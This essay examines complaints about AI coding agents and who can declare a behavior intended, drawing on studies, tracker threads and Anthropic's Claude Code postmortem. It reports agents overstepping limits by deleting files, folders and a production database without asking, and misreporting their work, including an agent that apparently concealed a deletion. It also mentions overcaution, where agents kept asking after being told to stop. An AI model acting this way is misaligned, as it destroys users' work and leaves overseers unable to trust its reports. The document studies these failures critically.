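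Suppose users would object to one deletion in a thousand, and a question takes ten seconds to answer. If a folder holds a day's work (eight hours), deleting it without asking loses the user about 29 seconds on average, so the agent should ask. If it holds files that the project can rebuild in two minutes, the average loss is about a tenth of a second, and asking wastes time. But the agent often doesn't know which kind of folder it has. Someone who has lost a day's work will file a report about the missing question, someone who has answered a hundred pointless questions may file a report about those, and both can be right.

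An agent's questions also become less useful when it asks too many, because a user who approves them by reflex is interrupted without being protected. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote.

Developers also differ in how much they want to supervise. When Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. The remaining 70% is unexplained and includes measurement error, so these figures support only tentative conclusions. They suggest that any single default for when agents should ask developers will annoy many of them.

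The expectation should therefore be, roughly, that an agent asks before an irreversible act *unless the user has already decided*. Luo and colleagues would accept this, since they count asking a user to reconfirm a settled decision as a fault. It would not have settled the Gemini CLI case, where the question was whether the request for a repair included permission to delete the backup.

### The same faults in 20,574 coding sessions

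People who file issues may be angrier than other users, or differ from them in other ways. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead examines logs of developers working with agents, which include complaints that never reach a tracker. The study covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, some in code editors and some on the command line. The developers had either put their chat histories in public repositories or opted in to public logging.

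An episode counted as misalignment only when the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. A language model flagged 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass removed almost half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

As with the tracker study, an episode can have more than one label:

| Fault | Tracker reports (Al Hasan and Biswas) | Session episodes (Tang and colleagues) |
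|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 40.4% | 38.3% |
| Going beyond the request or the permissions | 18.3% (authorization bypass) | 10.2% (self-initiated overreach) |
| Misreporting its own work | 15.7% deception, 9.7% fabrication, 9.1% false assurance | 22.6% |
| Misreading what the user wanted | No close match | 27.0% |
| Writing faulty code | Mostly excluded | 17.8% |
| Serious or lasting damage | 27.4% critical | 0.07% hard to reverse |

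Broken instructions top both lists, and false reports are also prominent. The shares for broken instructions, 40.4% and 38.3%, are close partly by coincidence, since the two groups of researchers used different definitions and filters. In sessions on the command line, where Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI mostly run, the share was higher, at 49.5%. Some of the complaints about broken instructions are about caution, with agents that kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop.

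The two sources disagree most about damage. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of episodes led only to wasted effort or lost trust for the developer, and 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for instance by finalizing a release without confirmation, or by rewriting a project's Git history and deleting uncommitted work.

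The obvious explanation for the gap is that developers correct small faults in the chat and use the tracker for serious ones. The session figure is probably also too low. The language model that graded damage agreed with the experts on only 64% of a test sample, and harm that surfaces later doesn't appear in a session's log. The session that created the $375-a-month database, for example, would have looked like a success. But when the researchers reran 500 sessions with a different model, hard-to-reverse damage still came to less than 2%, far below the 27% of tracker reports rated critical. Anyone who learned about coding agents only from issue trackers would greatly overestimate how often an objectionable act causes severe damage.

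In the logs, misalignment per user message fell from February 2025 to April 2026, while broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of what remained. The share of broken instructions grew both in editors and on the command line. The growth in the share of false reports is not statistically significant in either setting alone, so part of it may come from developers moving to the command line, where false reports are more common.

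### What counts of complaints leave out

Report counts don't measure how often agents misbehave, because they aren't adjusted for how much the agents are used. Al Hasan and Biswas applied 47 failure labels to issues from June 2025, 100 to those from July and 182 to those from August. Agents may have been behaving worse, or they may have had more users. Comparisons between tools have the same weakness, and the researchers attribute the concentration of reports in tools such as Claude Code to popularity and busy trackers.

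Session logs do make it possible to calculate rates. Tang and colleagues found about one episode for every 8 user messages in editors (0.132 per message) and one for every 20 on the command line (0.051). Users tend to assign larger tasks in each command-line message, so the lower rate doesn't show that agents behave better there.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures false reports more directly. The study compared 435 accounts that agents gave of their own work, sampled whether or not anyone had complained, with records of what the agents had done. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). A claim that went beyond the agent's evidence counted as unsupported even if it turned out to be true. The sessions came from one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used, so the studies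 are not fully independent.

Complaints also miss harm that nobody notices or mentions. Tang and colleagues' figures imply roughly 3,600 episodes of misreporting in 20,574 sessions, so at most 18% of sessions had a false report that the developer challenged. Yang and colleagues took only one account per session and found a problem in 37%. The definitions and the mix of sessions differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many false reports go unchallenged. That would fit the many silent errors among the agent-reactive bugs described earlier. Developers who fix an agent's mistake without comment also leave no complaint, and companies that handle incidents internally don't post them on GitHub.

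Even complaints that people file can be left out of the count. Al Hasan and Biswas removed issues that maintainers had tagged as duplicates before coding the rest. This is sensible for counting separate incidents, but a duplicate may come from a second user who ran into the same behavior, and that recurrence would help make the complaint evidence of a norm.

Users rarely open an issue to praise an agent. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared the instruction files that developers keep in their projects with the code changes that agents went on to make. It reports that agents followed the instructions more often than not, though they followed some consistently and others never. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload and 72% that agents made coding more enjoyable. Bug trackers contain almost none of this, and almost no record of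 the leftover files that agents deleted without asking and that nobody missed. Those deletions matter for deciding when an agent should ask, because without them there is no way to estimate how often deleting without asking causes a problem.

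## Who can declare behavior intended

A vendor can answer a conduct report by saying, usually in a comment or a label, that the agent behaved as intended. How much this should count depends on the authority of the person who says it, and "authority" can mean at least three things:

- permission to close the thread;
- knowledge of what the company built and why;
- a right to set the rule for other people.

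Permission to close an issue and knowledge of why the agent behaves as it does often belong to different people. A support worker with the triage role can close any issue in the repository without having seen any of the agent's code. An engineer who helped train the model may know a good deal about why it deletes files but have no role in the repository.

| Who | Can close the thread | Knows what the company built and why | Can set the rule |
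|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | Yes | Often for the harness, less so for the model | For the product, as far as the company lets them |
| Model developers | Only with a role in the repository | Training goals and test results, but seldom the cause of a single act | For the model, through training |
| Paying users | Only their own reports | Little, though they know what they asked for | For their own projects |
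| Wider community | Only their own reports | What happens across many projects, and any public source code | By persuasion, or in their own version of open-source code |
| Outside bodies | No | Whatever they can test or demand to see | Courts and legislatures can bind the vendor, while most others can only advise |

Paying for a tool gives users no extra permissions on GitHub. But a coding agent is a vendor's product working on a user's files. Vendors already decide what their products do, and users already decide what may happen to their files, so both have a reasonable claim to set the rule for when an agent may delete a file.

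### Who prevailed in older trackers

People in open-source projects argued in public about what their software should do long before coding agents existed. *Negotiation and the Coordination of Information and Activity* (Sandusky and Gasser, 2005) studied how people in one such community negotiated over bug reports. An earlier paper from the same research, *How Negotiation Shapes Coordination in Distributed Software Problem Management* (Sandusky, Gasser and Ripoche, 2004), described a systematic random sample of 385 reports from a tracker that held about 182,000.

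Negotiation appeared in 61% of the sample. The most common topic was whether there was a problem at all (25% of reports), followed by the best design for a fix (22%) and how to manage the report (14%). The 61% probably overstates how much people argued, because a single remark on a negotiable point counted as negotiation even if nobody replied to it.

In one example, a new version of a program had lost the small tabs that brought hidden toolbars back. The reporter wanted to stop people from hiding the main menu bar, since other applications didn't allow it. Someone else replied that the missing tabs were the problem, and the menu bar stayed collapsible. Both thought the program was broken, but they disagreed about how it should work.

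People in this community did not negotiate the format of a report or the list of ways to resolve one, though such lists matter. Reagle's *Interpretations of Bug Tracking Software* quotes the list from Bugzilla, the tracker built for Mozilla. Its WONTFIX resolution covered both a real bug that nobody would ever fix and a report about a "feature", much as GitHub's "not planned" does now. So a developer could reject a complaint without saying whether the behavior was intended.

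Ko and Chilana (2011), in *Design, discussion, and dissent in open bug reports*, looked for more heated threads among reports about Firefox, the Linux kernel and Facebook's programming interface that developers had resolved as fixed, invalid or not to be fixed. They ranked the reports by how often people used words such as "I", "you" and "IMHO", and sampled 100 from the top 300, about a million words in all. Each researcher coded half the sample, and they checked their agreement only informally.

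In 63 of the 100 reports, developers quickly agreed on what the program should do and moved on to the code. Another 19 had wide-ranging discussions that also involved users. Developers ended about a third of those with a decision, and the rest stopped when another change made the question moot. In the remaining 18, the discussion converged on a proposed change, but developers typically vetoed it and rarely gave a reason. One commenter wrote, "Personal opinions of those who have power to fix this prevail, by definition."

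The researchers also found that people agreed more easily when they could measure the quality they disagreed about. Disagreements about values tended to need someone with authority to settle them. Many reports about agent conduct are disagreements about values, since no measurement can show whether an agent should ask before it tidies up.

The sample was deliberately contentious, so it is weak evidence about ordinary reports. The commenter's rule also assumes that the people who decide can make the change themselves. That was reasonable for a browser, whose developers could edit the code that caused the problem. The maintainer of a coding agent can reject a complaint about the model but may be unable to retrain it.

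### The vendor's argument

The case for giving the vendor the last word goes roughly like this:

1. Behavior is intended if its maker chose it.
2. The maker knows what it chose.
3. So the maker's word settles the matter.

The premises concern only the company's choices, so at best they show that the company intended the behavior. The user may still have a legitimate complaint.

The maker chose the harness settings, but trained behavior is harder to trace to a choice. OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*. The model edits files with a tool called apply_patch, and OpenAI found reports that when an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again.

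OpenAI called this "correct in the limit", presumably because the file ends up right if both steps succeed. If something interrupts the agent between them, the user has no file. The company planned to train the habit out of future models and to limit risky sequences of edits in the meantime. It seems unlikely that anyone at OpenAI chose the habit.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach a model to depart from the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI treats such a departure as a serious bug and fixes it by changing either the behavior or the document. Changing the document would make the behavior intended after the fact. This could be sensible, since training may accidentally produce a better way of working. But a user who is told "that's intended" would want to know whether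 the company decided this before the release or after the complaint.

A vendor can reply that it needs to choose only a policy, not every act. That supports a weaker version of the premise, in which the vendor can truthfully call a cleanup policy intended, but not the loss of a particular folder.

The people who work for an agent's maker may not all know which behaviors the company chose. OpenAI says dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec and that nobody can keep the full set of behaviors, the training process and the consequences in their head. An employee who answers an issue may have asked the right colleague, or may be inferring the company's intention from the code, as an outsider would.

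Outsiders are usually in a worse position than maintainers to judge whether behavior was intended. *The Secret Life of Bugs*, a field study with a survey of software professionals, found that the history of even a simple bug depends heavily on social, organizational and technical knowledge. Automated analysis of the records gave incomplete and often wrong accounts of how people had coordinated. This is a good reason to take a maintainer's explanation seriously, particularly if it includes details missing from the thread.

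A vendor's claim that a behavior is intended is easier to check if the company wrote the decision down before anyone complained. That was partly why OpenAI introduced the Model Spec in 2024. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the value of being clear "when something is a bug vs. a decision". Joanne Jang, who worked on the document, told The Verge that she hoped to separate arguments about bugs from arguments about principles that people don't share. OpenAI says many of Codex's finer design decisions are recorded in GitHub issues and pull requests.

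A Codex user who has lost a folder can find useful guidance on side effects in the Model Spec. It tells models to weigh finishing the task quickly against, among other things, minimizing irreversible actions and avoiding bad surprises. But the document describes the model and leaves out much of the product around it, so the user can't learn from it whether the harness should have asked for confirmation. OpenAI also aims to write it up to three months ahead of what its models do, so some of the behavior it describes is still only planned.

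Even if both premises were true, the behavior could still be unacceptable. Reagle describes how, in 2004, Sebastian Laout filed a bug report about the five-page form that KDE, a desktop environment for Linux, made people go through to report a bug. Laout listed the form's inefficiencies step by step. Daniel Naber replied that without the form the project would be overwhelmed by duplicates and poor reports, and invited Laout to send code for a better one. The report was eventually marked WONTFIX.

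Nobody doubted that the form was deliberate. Laout objected that it wasted people's time, and Naber explained why the project needed it. Simply calling the form "intended" would not have answered the objection. *What Is a ‘Bug’?* argues that a maintainer's expertise doesn't make such a judgment objective. Maintainers can also change their minds, as Anthropic did in spring 2026 about a Claude Code default that users had disputed in issue #42796.

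### The vendor's best replies

A vendor could concede all this and still claim the final decision because it is responsible for the product. It pays for support and may have to defend the product in court, while a commenter who demands a prompt before every deletion loses nothing if the prompts drive other customers away. This is a good reason to let the vendor decide what it ships, but a weaker reason to let it decide which complaints are legitimate, because the user bears the loss when a file disappears.

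Companies may be held responsible for behavior they didn't intend. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. If this one adviser's prediction is right, a company that says "we never intended that" may weaken its own defence.

The vendor also has to consider users who never file an issue. Mozilla faced this problem when its tracker let people vote for bugs. According to Reagle, Mozilla's quality advocate Asa Dotzler said in 2002 that votes were not the deciding factor. People who filed reports were a tiny fraction of Mozilla's users and probably not representative of the rest, and nobody could vote against a request. The people who comment on a coding agent's tracker are unlikely to be much more representative, so fifty angry comments don't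 prove that a default is wrong.

This is probably the vendor's strongest reply. A company that records how people use its agent could know, for example, how often they reject a proposed deletion, which no outsider could learn from the tracker. But its case then depends on the data, which other people can weigh only if the company publishes the figures. If it only says that most users prefer the current behavior, other people have to trust the company. Where users want different things, as developers evidently do about supervision, the vendor may be able to offer a setting instead of one rule.

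Someone eventually has to decide what behavior is intended. Two-thirds of the wide-ranging discussions in Ko and Chilana's sample ended only because later events made them moot, and a team that waited for agreement on every default would release very little. An imperfect decision can be better than none, especially if users can see it and work around it.

Finally, a vendor can say that anyone who disagrees is free to leave. Reagle notes that open-source developers can argue they need only satisfy themselves, because others can copy the code and build their own version. This argument is weaker for agents. Someone who copies the Codex harness can add a confirmation prompt but can't retrain OpenAI's model, and Claude Code's users don't have the agent's source code to copy. Users can switch to a competitor, but they may dislike other choices it has made.

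A vendor's word should usually be enough to establish that it chose a setting or a general policy. Its word is much weaker evidence about why a model did something on one occasion. The vendor may decide to keep a behavior that users find unacceptable, but those users don't have to agree that it is acceptable.

### A deleted script in Cursor

The problem gets harder when different companies make the harness and the model. In *CRITICAL*, a thread on Cursor's forum from about March 2026, a user reported that the agent had deleted their main Python script during a purely conceptual conversation. The user opened the log of the agent's "thoughts" and found "Oh no, I shouldn't have deleted the file!" According to the user, the agent then hid the deletion.

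The user asked for a safeguard or mandatory confirmation before the agent modifies or deletes any file. They also asked that, if the agent deletes something by mistake, it stop, tell the user and suggest how to recover it.

Someone replying for Cursor treated the deletion and the concealment separately. They called the deletion a known issue that could happen if the user had set the agent to run everything automatically and had turned off File-Deletion Protection. With the protection on, the agent would ask before each deletion. They attributed the concealment to the model, saying that how it phrases its answer "is behavior of the LLM itself, not Cursor." They also suggested ways to restore the file and said the report would help the team set priorities.

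The part about the deletion is informative and slightly evasive. It describes a combination of settings that Cursor offers, so the company presumably chose to allow deletion without a prompt. But it also calls the result a known issue, which suggests the company isn't happy with it. The user hadn't said which settings were on, and whoever replied didn't ask. The reply also didn't explain why a conceptual question should lead to a deletion under any settings. A user who allows every command has arguably agreed to deletions that serve a task, but this user hadn't given the agent a task.

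The concealment is harder to judge. The user quoted only part of the log, and the quotation continues with the idea that the agent should tell the user to restore the file from a backup, which could be the start of an admission. The user had seen the whole exchange and read it as a decision to keep quiet, but the quoted words alone don't show this.

If the agent did keep quiet, Cursor was right that the model produced the words. Cursor's engineers can't retrain another company's model, and they may not know why it answered as it did. But the user had selected Auto, a mode in which Cursor picks the model. Cursor also controls the harness that runs the agent's commands, so it could display "deleted main.py" next to the agent's answer, whatever the model wrote. Cursor could therefore have met much of the demand for honesty without changing the model.

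The user couldn't easily take the complaint to the model's developer either. The agent had said it was GPT-5.1, but the reply warned that models can misidentify themselves and didn't say which model Auto had picked. Cursor could close the thread and knew how the harness worked, while the unidentified developer knew how the model had been trained. The user had the best claim to decide what happened to the script. No one in the thread said that hiding a deletion was intended, and no one promised to stop it. The forum software closed the topic 22 days after the last reply.

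A vendor that makes both parts can't pass a complaint to another company. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its GPT-5.6 models had unexpectedly deleted files. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* mentions an investor who said he lost almost all the files on his Mac and an engineer who said he lost a production database.

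Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained that the deletions were most common when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review (reproduced in Willison 2026). He said the model would try to create a temporary folder by redefining HOME, the variable that holds the location of a user's personal folder, and then delete the personal folder by mistake.

Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake", which concedes that nobody intended the deletion. His account is more useful than Cursor's because he identifies both the settings and the model's error. But he leaves open whether full access should allow an agent to erase a user's personal folder without asking, which only OpenAI can decide. The company chose to offer full access, and its users can reasonably ask it to defend that choice.

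### When outsiders reject "by design"

Courts, security researchers and government agencies can disagree with a vendor without having a role in the repository. Clear cases of them overruling a "by design" reply about a coding agent's behavior are hard to find. The two closest cases involve a protocol that many agents use and a shopping agent.

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect models to outside tools and data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*, researchers at OX Security reported a serious weakness in how the protocol's standard software kits start programs on a user's machine. Anthropic told them that the behavior was "expected" and declined to change it. Developers who built on the kits inherited the weakness by default.

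Anthropic was well placed to say what it had expected, but that did not settle whether everyone else should accept the risk. The company had given the protocol to a foundation in December 2025, and OpenAI and Google had adopted it, so Anthropic was no longer the only organization with a claim to set the rule.

The US National Security Agency published its own guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, in May 2026. Arcade's *The NSA says MCP proliferation has outpaced security* quotes the agency's view that the protocol had "a flexible and underspecified design", which gave developers freedom but left them unsure how to use it safely. This supports the researchers' general concern that the design leaves too much to individual developers, but the agency was commenting on the protocol as a whole, not ruling on Anthropic's reply.

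The shopping case, which went to court, involved Perplexity's Comet browser, whose assistant can browse and buy things on Amazon from a user's account. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that it would not authorize the company's AI products to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to add the identifying text that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant.

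Perplexity's intention was clear, so the dispute was about whose permission counted. In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against Perplexity while the case continued. The court thought Perplexity had probably broken federal and state anti-hacking laws because Amazon had not authorized the access, even if Amazon's customers had. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the order on 4 August (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Its central holding was that the user, not Perplexity or its assistant, accesses Amazon (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity*, 2026).

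Perplexity's design choice stands for now. The appeals court based its holding on the role of the user who had sent the assistant shopping, not on the company's statement that it had chosen the design. The court limited its ruling to the facts before it and, according to Retail Insight Network, set no broader principles for AI agents. A case about an agent that ignores its user's instructions, as many agents in conduct reports do, would involve quite different facts.

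## A default declared intended and then reversed: Claude Code in spring 2026

On April 6, 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, responded to a widely read complaint by saying that one of the product's default settings was a considered choice. Anthropic reversed the default the next day, and on April 23 it said the choice had been wrong.

The effort setting influences how much reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, Claude writes out before it acts. More thinking generally improves the result, but the user waits longer and uses more of their subscription allowance. Anthropic had lowered the default effort level from high to medium in early March.

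### The report of April 2

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed issue #42796 on April 2. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she complained that the agent now ignored instructions, suggested incorrect fixes and claimed to have finished work it hadn't. Many users had made the same complaints, but hers came with a long statistical report on 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which are the model's requests to read or edit a file or run a command.

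Claude analyzed the logs and wrote the report, which ends with a plea to restore its ability to think. Laurenzo's collaborator Ben Vanik built the analysis tools and posted the text online as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). He described the data as his own, so the figures probably reflect one very heavy user and not a whole department at AMD.

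The report's main measure was how much code the agent read before it changed anything:

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files the agent had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| March 8 to 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% |

The other was early stopping. Vanik had written a script that ran whenever the agent tried to end its turn. If the agent's last message contained a phrase such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue?", the script sent it an instruction to continue. Claude reported that the script had done this 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before that date.

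The count of early stops is weak evidence. The report's breakdown by category totals 149, but its breakdown by date totals 176. More seriously, Vanik added each phrase to the script after an incident in which the agent used it, so the script could not have caught anything before the trouble began. Searching the older logs for the same phrases would have given a fairer comparison, but Claude did not describe doing that.

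The reading figures are better, though their baseline is thin because Vanik had lost most of his January logs. The report's percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the first period and about 14,000 in the second, with roughly four times as many tool calls per day. He was clearly using the agent differently by then. In March he also went from running a few sessions at a time to ten or more, which partly explains an estimate that his usage would have cost 122 times as much that month as in February. Reads per edit fell sharply, from 6.6 to 2.0, and the agent may well have become worse, but it is hard to separate a change in the agent from a change in the work using one person's logs.

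### Cherny's reply

Cherny replied on the issue on April 6 and posted the same text on the discussion site Hacker News under the username bcherny. He thanked Laurenzo for the analysis and addressed two of its findings.

Claude had linked the decline to a change that Anthropic rolled out between March 5 and 12, after which the logs no longer contained the model's thinking. Cherny wrote that the change affected only the display, that the model was still thinking as before, and that an analysis of stored logs might mistake hidden thinking for missing thinking.

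This was a reasonable answer to the suspicion about hidden thinking, but it didn't explain an earlier drop. Claude had estimated that typical thinking length had fallen 67% by late February, when the logs still contained all of the thinking.

Cherny pointed to two other changes to explain that drop. On February 9, Anthropic had released the model Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how long it thinks instead of working within a fixed budget. On March 3 (March 4 in Anthropic's later account), the company had made medium effort the default because it found this level "a sweet spot" between intelligence, speed and cost for most users. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain a drop in February.

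Cherny defended the medium default by saying that Anthropic had evaluated it, announced it in a dialog and let users choose a higher level. He also said the company would test a high default for Teams and Enterprise customers.

Some users objected to how Anthropic had made the change. One said they had learned of the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they lost about a day of work as a result. Another thought a dialog with an opt-out was not enough for such a change, and that Anthropic should have made everyone choose a level. Both disagreed with Cherny about what a vendor owes its users when it changes a default, but neither doubted that Anthropic had intended this one.

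### Closed as completed

Anthropic closed the issue around the time Cherny replied. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* attributes the closure to the company without naming an employee. Hacker News users held Cherny responsible. One of them said the issue had been closed as "completed" and doubted that this captured the feedback. Cherny answered that this looked like "a fairly clear default effort issue" and asked what he had not addressed.

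Closing the issue as "completed" rather than "not planned" was odd, because the reply mostly defended the product's behavior. On April 6 Anthropic had promised Laurenzo only a test that might not cover her plan.

VibeCodeHQ reports that Laurenzo answered that no combination of effort settings had kept the agent from stopping early or taking the easiest path. In Hacker News' *Issue*, the main discussion of the complaint, a user called noxa, who claimed to have written the report, said they had already set effort to the maximum and turned off adaptive thinking. If so, Cherny's suggested settings could not have helped them.

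Many other users were angry. One called the closure a slap in the face after so much unpaid work for Anthropic. But a few praised Cherny for answering customers in public, and others dismissed the report as AI-generated slop. Several heavy users said they had seen no decline, typically because they broke their work into small, closely reviewed steps. One of them pointed to an independent performance tracker that showed no problem.

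About five hours after his first reply, Cherny posted a more specific diagnosis. A user who already ran Claude Code at high effort had sent him the identifiers of five sessions. Cherny read the transcripts and confirmed that every request had gone out at high effort, "so this isn't the effort default." The model had done no thinking on the turns where it invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages, but had been correct on the turns with deep reasoning. He said that adaptive thinking seemed to be allocating too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested turning it off while his team investigated.

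The user tried this and soon reported more poor results, although another user said it made a huge difference. Someone else asked Cherny to post the new finding on the issue, because not everyone reads Hacker News. Another commenter defended him, saying he had received new data since his first reply and didn't yet know the cause. This is a fair defence of the first reply, but it does little to justify Anthropic leaving the issue closed. Anyone who read only Cherny's original reply on GitHub would have thought that a higher effort level should fix the problem.

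### The postmortem of April 23

On April 23, Anthropic published an engineering postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced users' complaints to three changes.

Anthropic wrote in its postmortem that making medium the default effort level in Claude Code was "the wrong tradeoff". It had lowered the default because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program appeared frozen. Users then complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting more visible, but most people stayed on medium. After more complaints, it reversed the decision on April 7. By April 23, the default for all users was high or, for the newer Opus 4.7, xhigh, an even higher level. The postmortem does not specify whether everyone received the higher default on April 7.

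On April 6, Cherny had given much the same reasons for the medium default, so the company had changed its judgment of the tradeoff more than its account of the facts. It also chose not to treat the many users who stayed on medium as supporters of the default, which was probably wise because people often keep a default without having an opinion about it. A vendor can learn little from usage data about what silent users want if nobody has asked them.

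The second change contained a bug. On March 26, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session idle for more than an hour by clearing the model's old thinking once, when the user came back. The code instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster, because the program could no longer reuse stored text as cheaply. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

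Finally, on April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. In it, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic found that the line reduced code quality and removed it on April 20.

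Some users were still dissatisfied. InfoQ (2026) relays a complaint that it felt deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results that relied on an older one. Anthropic promised tighter controls on such changes, and said it would explain its product decisions on a new X account and in threads on GitHub.

### Why Anthropic's own tests missed the faults

Anthropic wrote that neither its staff's everyday use nor its evaluations, the standard tests it runs on its models and products, initially reproduced the problems.

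Anthropic's tests did show that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence with much less waiting on most tasks. Anthropic considered that trade-off acceptable, but users didn't. Even with a more precise measurement of the loss, someone would still have had to decide how much intelligence to give up for speed.

The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and a test that runs a task straight through would presumably never create such a session. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to identify the cause.

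VibeCodeHQ reports that when someone asked Cherny whether he knew of any internal change that could have caused the decline, he said there were none. A maintainer can honestly give that answer while a bug is active, because it covers only what the company has discovered.

Anthropic tested the word limits internally for several weeks and saw no sign of a problem. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The original tests had not covered the kind of work that the limits harmed.

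Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version, to run broad evaluations on every change to the system prompt, and to release changes gradually if they might make the agent less intelligent.

### Which claims held up

Claude's report used data from January 30 to April 1, which overlaps unevenly with the changes that Anthropic confirmed:

| Change | In effect | Overlap with the report's data |
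|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking | From February 9 | Over seven weeks |
| Medium effort as the default | March 3 or 4 to April 7 | About four weeks |
| Thinking hidden from users | Rolled out March 5 to 12 | About four weeks, partial at first |
| Caching bug | March 26 to April 10 | The last seven days |
| Word limits | April 16 to 20 | None |

Users were right that Claude Code had deteriorated and that, at least from March 26, it had become forgetful. Anthropic accepted that it should not have reduced thinking by default. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a commentary on the postmortem, Willison (2026) noted that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems" and that the problems were in the harness, not the models.

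The report's theory about hidden thinking held up less well. Claude had written that the rollout "correlates precisely" with the decline, but in its own weekly figures, reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the week after, well before Anthropic hid any thinking.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing thinking because it was short of computing power. Anthropic denied that the new default had anything to do with a shortage, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). The report does not prove otherwise. Claude compared hours of the day and found that thinking had become more variable after March 8. On average, though, it was shorter outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what users had expected. Claude still took the variation as a sign of rationing. The suspicion wasn't foolish, since the company did have more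 demand than it could easily serve.

The decline in February is still unexplained. None of the three changes in the postmortem began before March, and the report's main comparison ends on March 23, before the caching bug existed. The medium default is the only confirmed fault that could have affected those figures, and noxa said they had overridden it. The postmortem may therefore explain very little of what the report measured, even though many people thought it vindicated the report.

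Adaptive thinking fits the dates better. Cherny had seen it fail in another user's sessions, but Anthropic does not mention it in the postmortem. Noxa claimed to have turned adaptive thinking off too, but did not say when. The change in how Vanik used the agent may explain some of the fall, as may a fault that nobody has identified.

### What changed Anthropic's mind

rentierdigital's blog post *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks* argues that Laurenzo's report forced Anthropic to confess. The order of events fits this account, but Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, a month before she filed the issue. The postmortem credits users who sent feedback from inside the program or posted specific, reproducible examples online, but it doesn't mention her report.

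Anthropic has an interest in presenting the outcome as the result of its normal channels, but the exchange on Hacker News suggests that specific examples did help. With five transcripts, Cherny could find the turns on which the model had not thought at all. The statistics from 6,852 sessions showed a pattern with many possible causes, and he answered by describing the settings. VibeCodeHQ reports that, in a follow-up on the issue, he asked Laurenzo for transcripts too.

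Public attention probably affected when Cherny replied. The issue had been open for four days, including a weekend, when someone posted it on Hacker News on April 6. He answered there about four hours later. Laurenzo's job at AMD may have drawn some of that attention, since press coverage led with it. An unknown developer with the same logs might have waited longer for an answer, but there is no case to compare with hers.

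Much of the press coverage came too late to explain the reversal on April 7 or the caching fix on April 10. Fortune (2026) reported on the backlash on April 14 and Axios on April 16. Coverage may have done more to prompt the postmortem. By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that others accused Anthropic of having "gaslit" them by implying that nothing was wrong. OpenAI released a competing model on the day the postmortem appeared. But an executive quoted by LeadDev observed that the postmortem also came only days after the last fix, and that a company would normally wait until then to explain what had happened.

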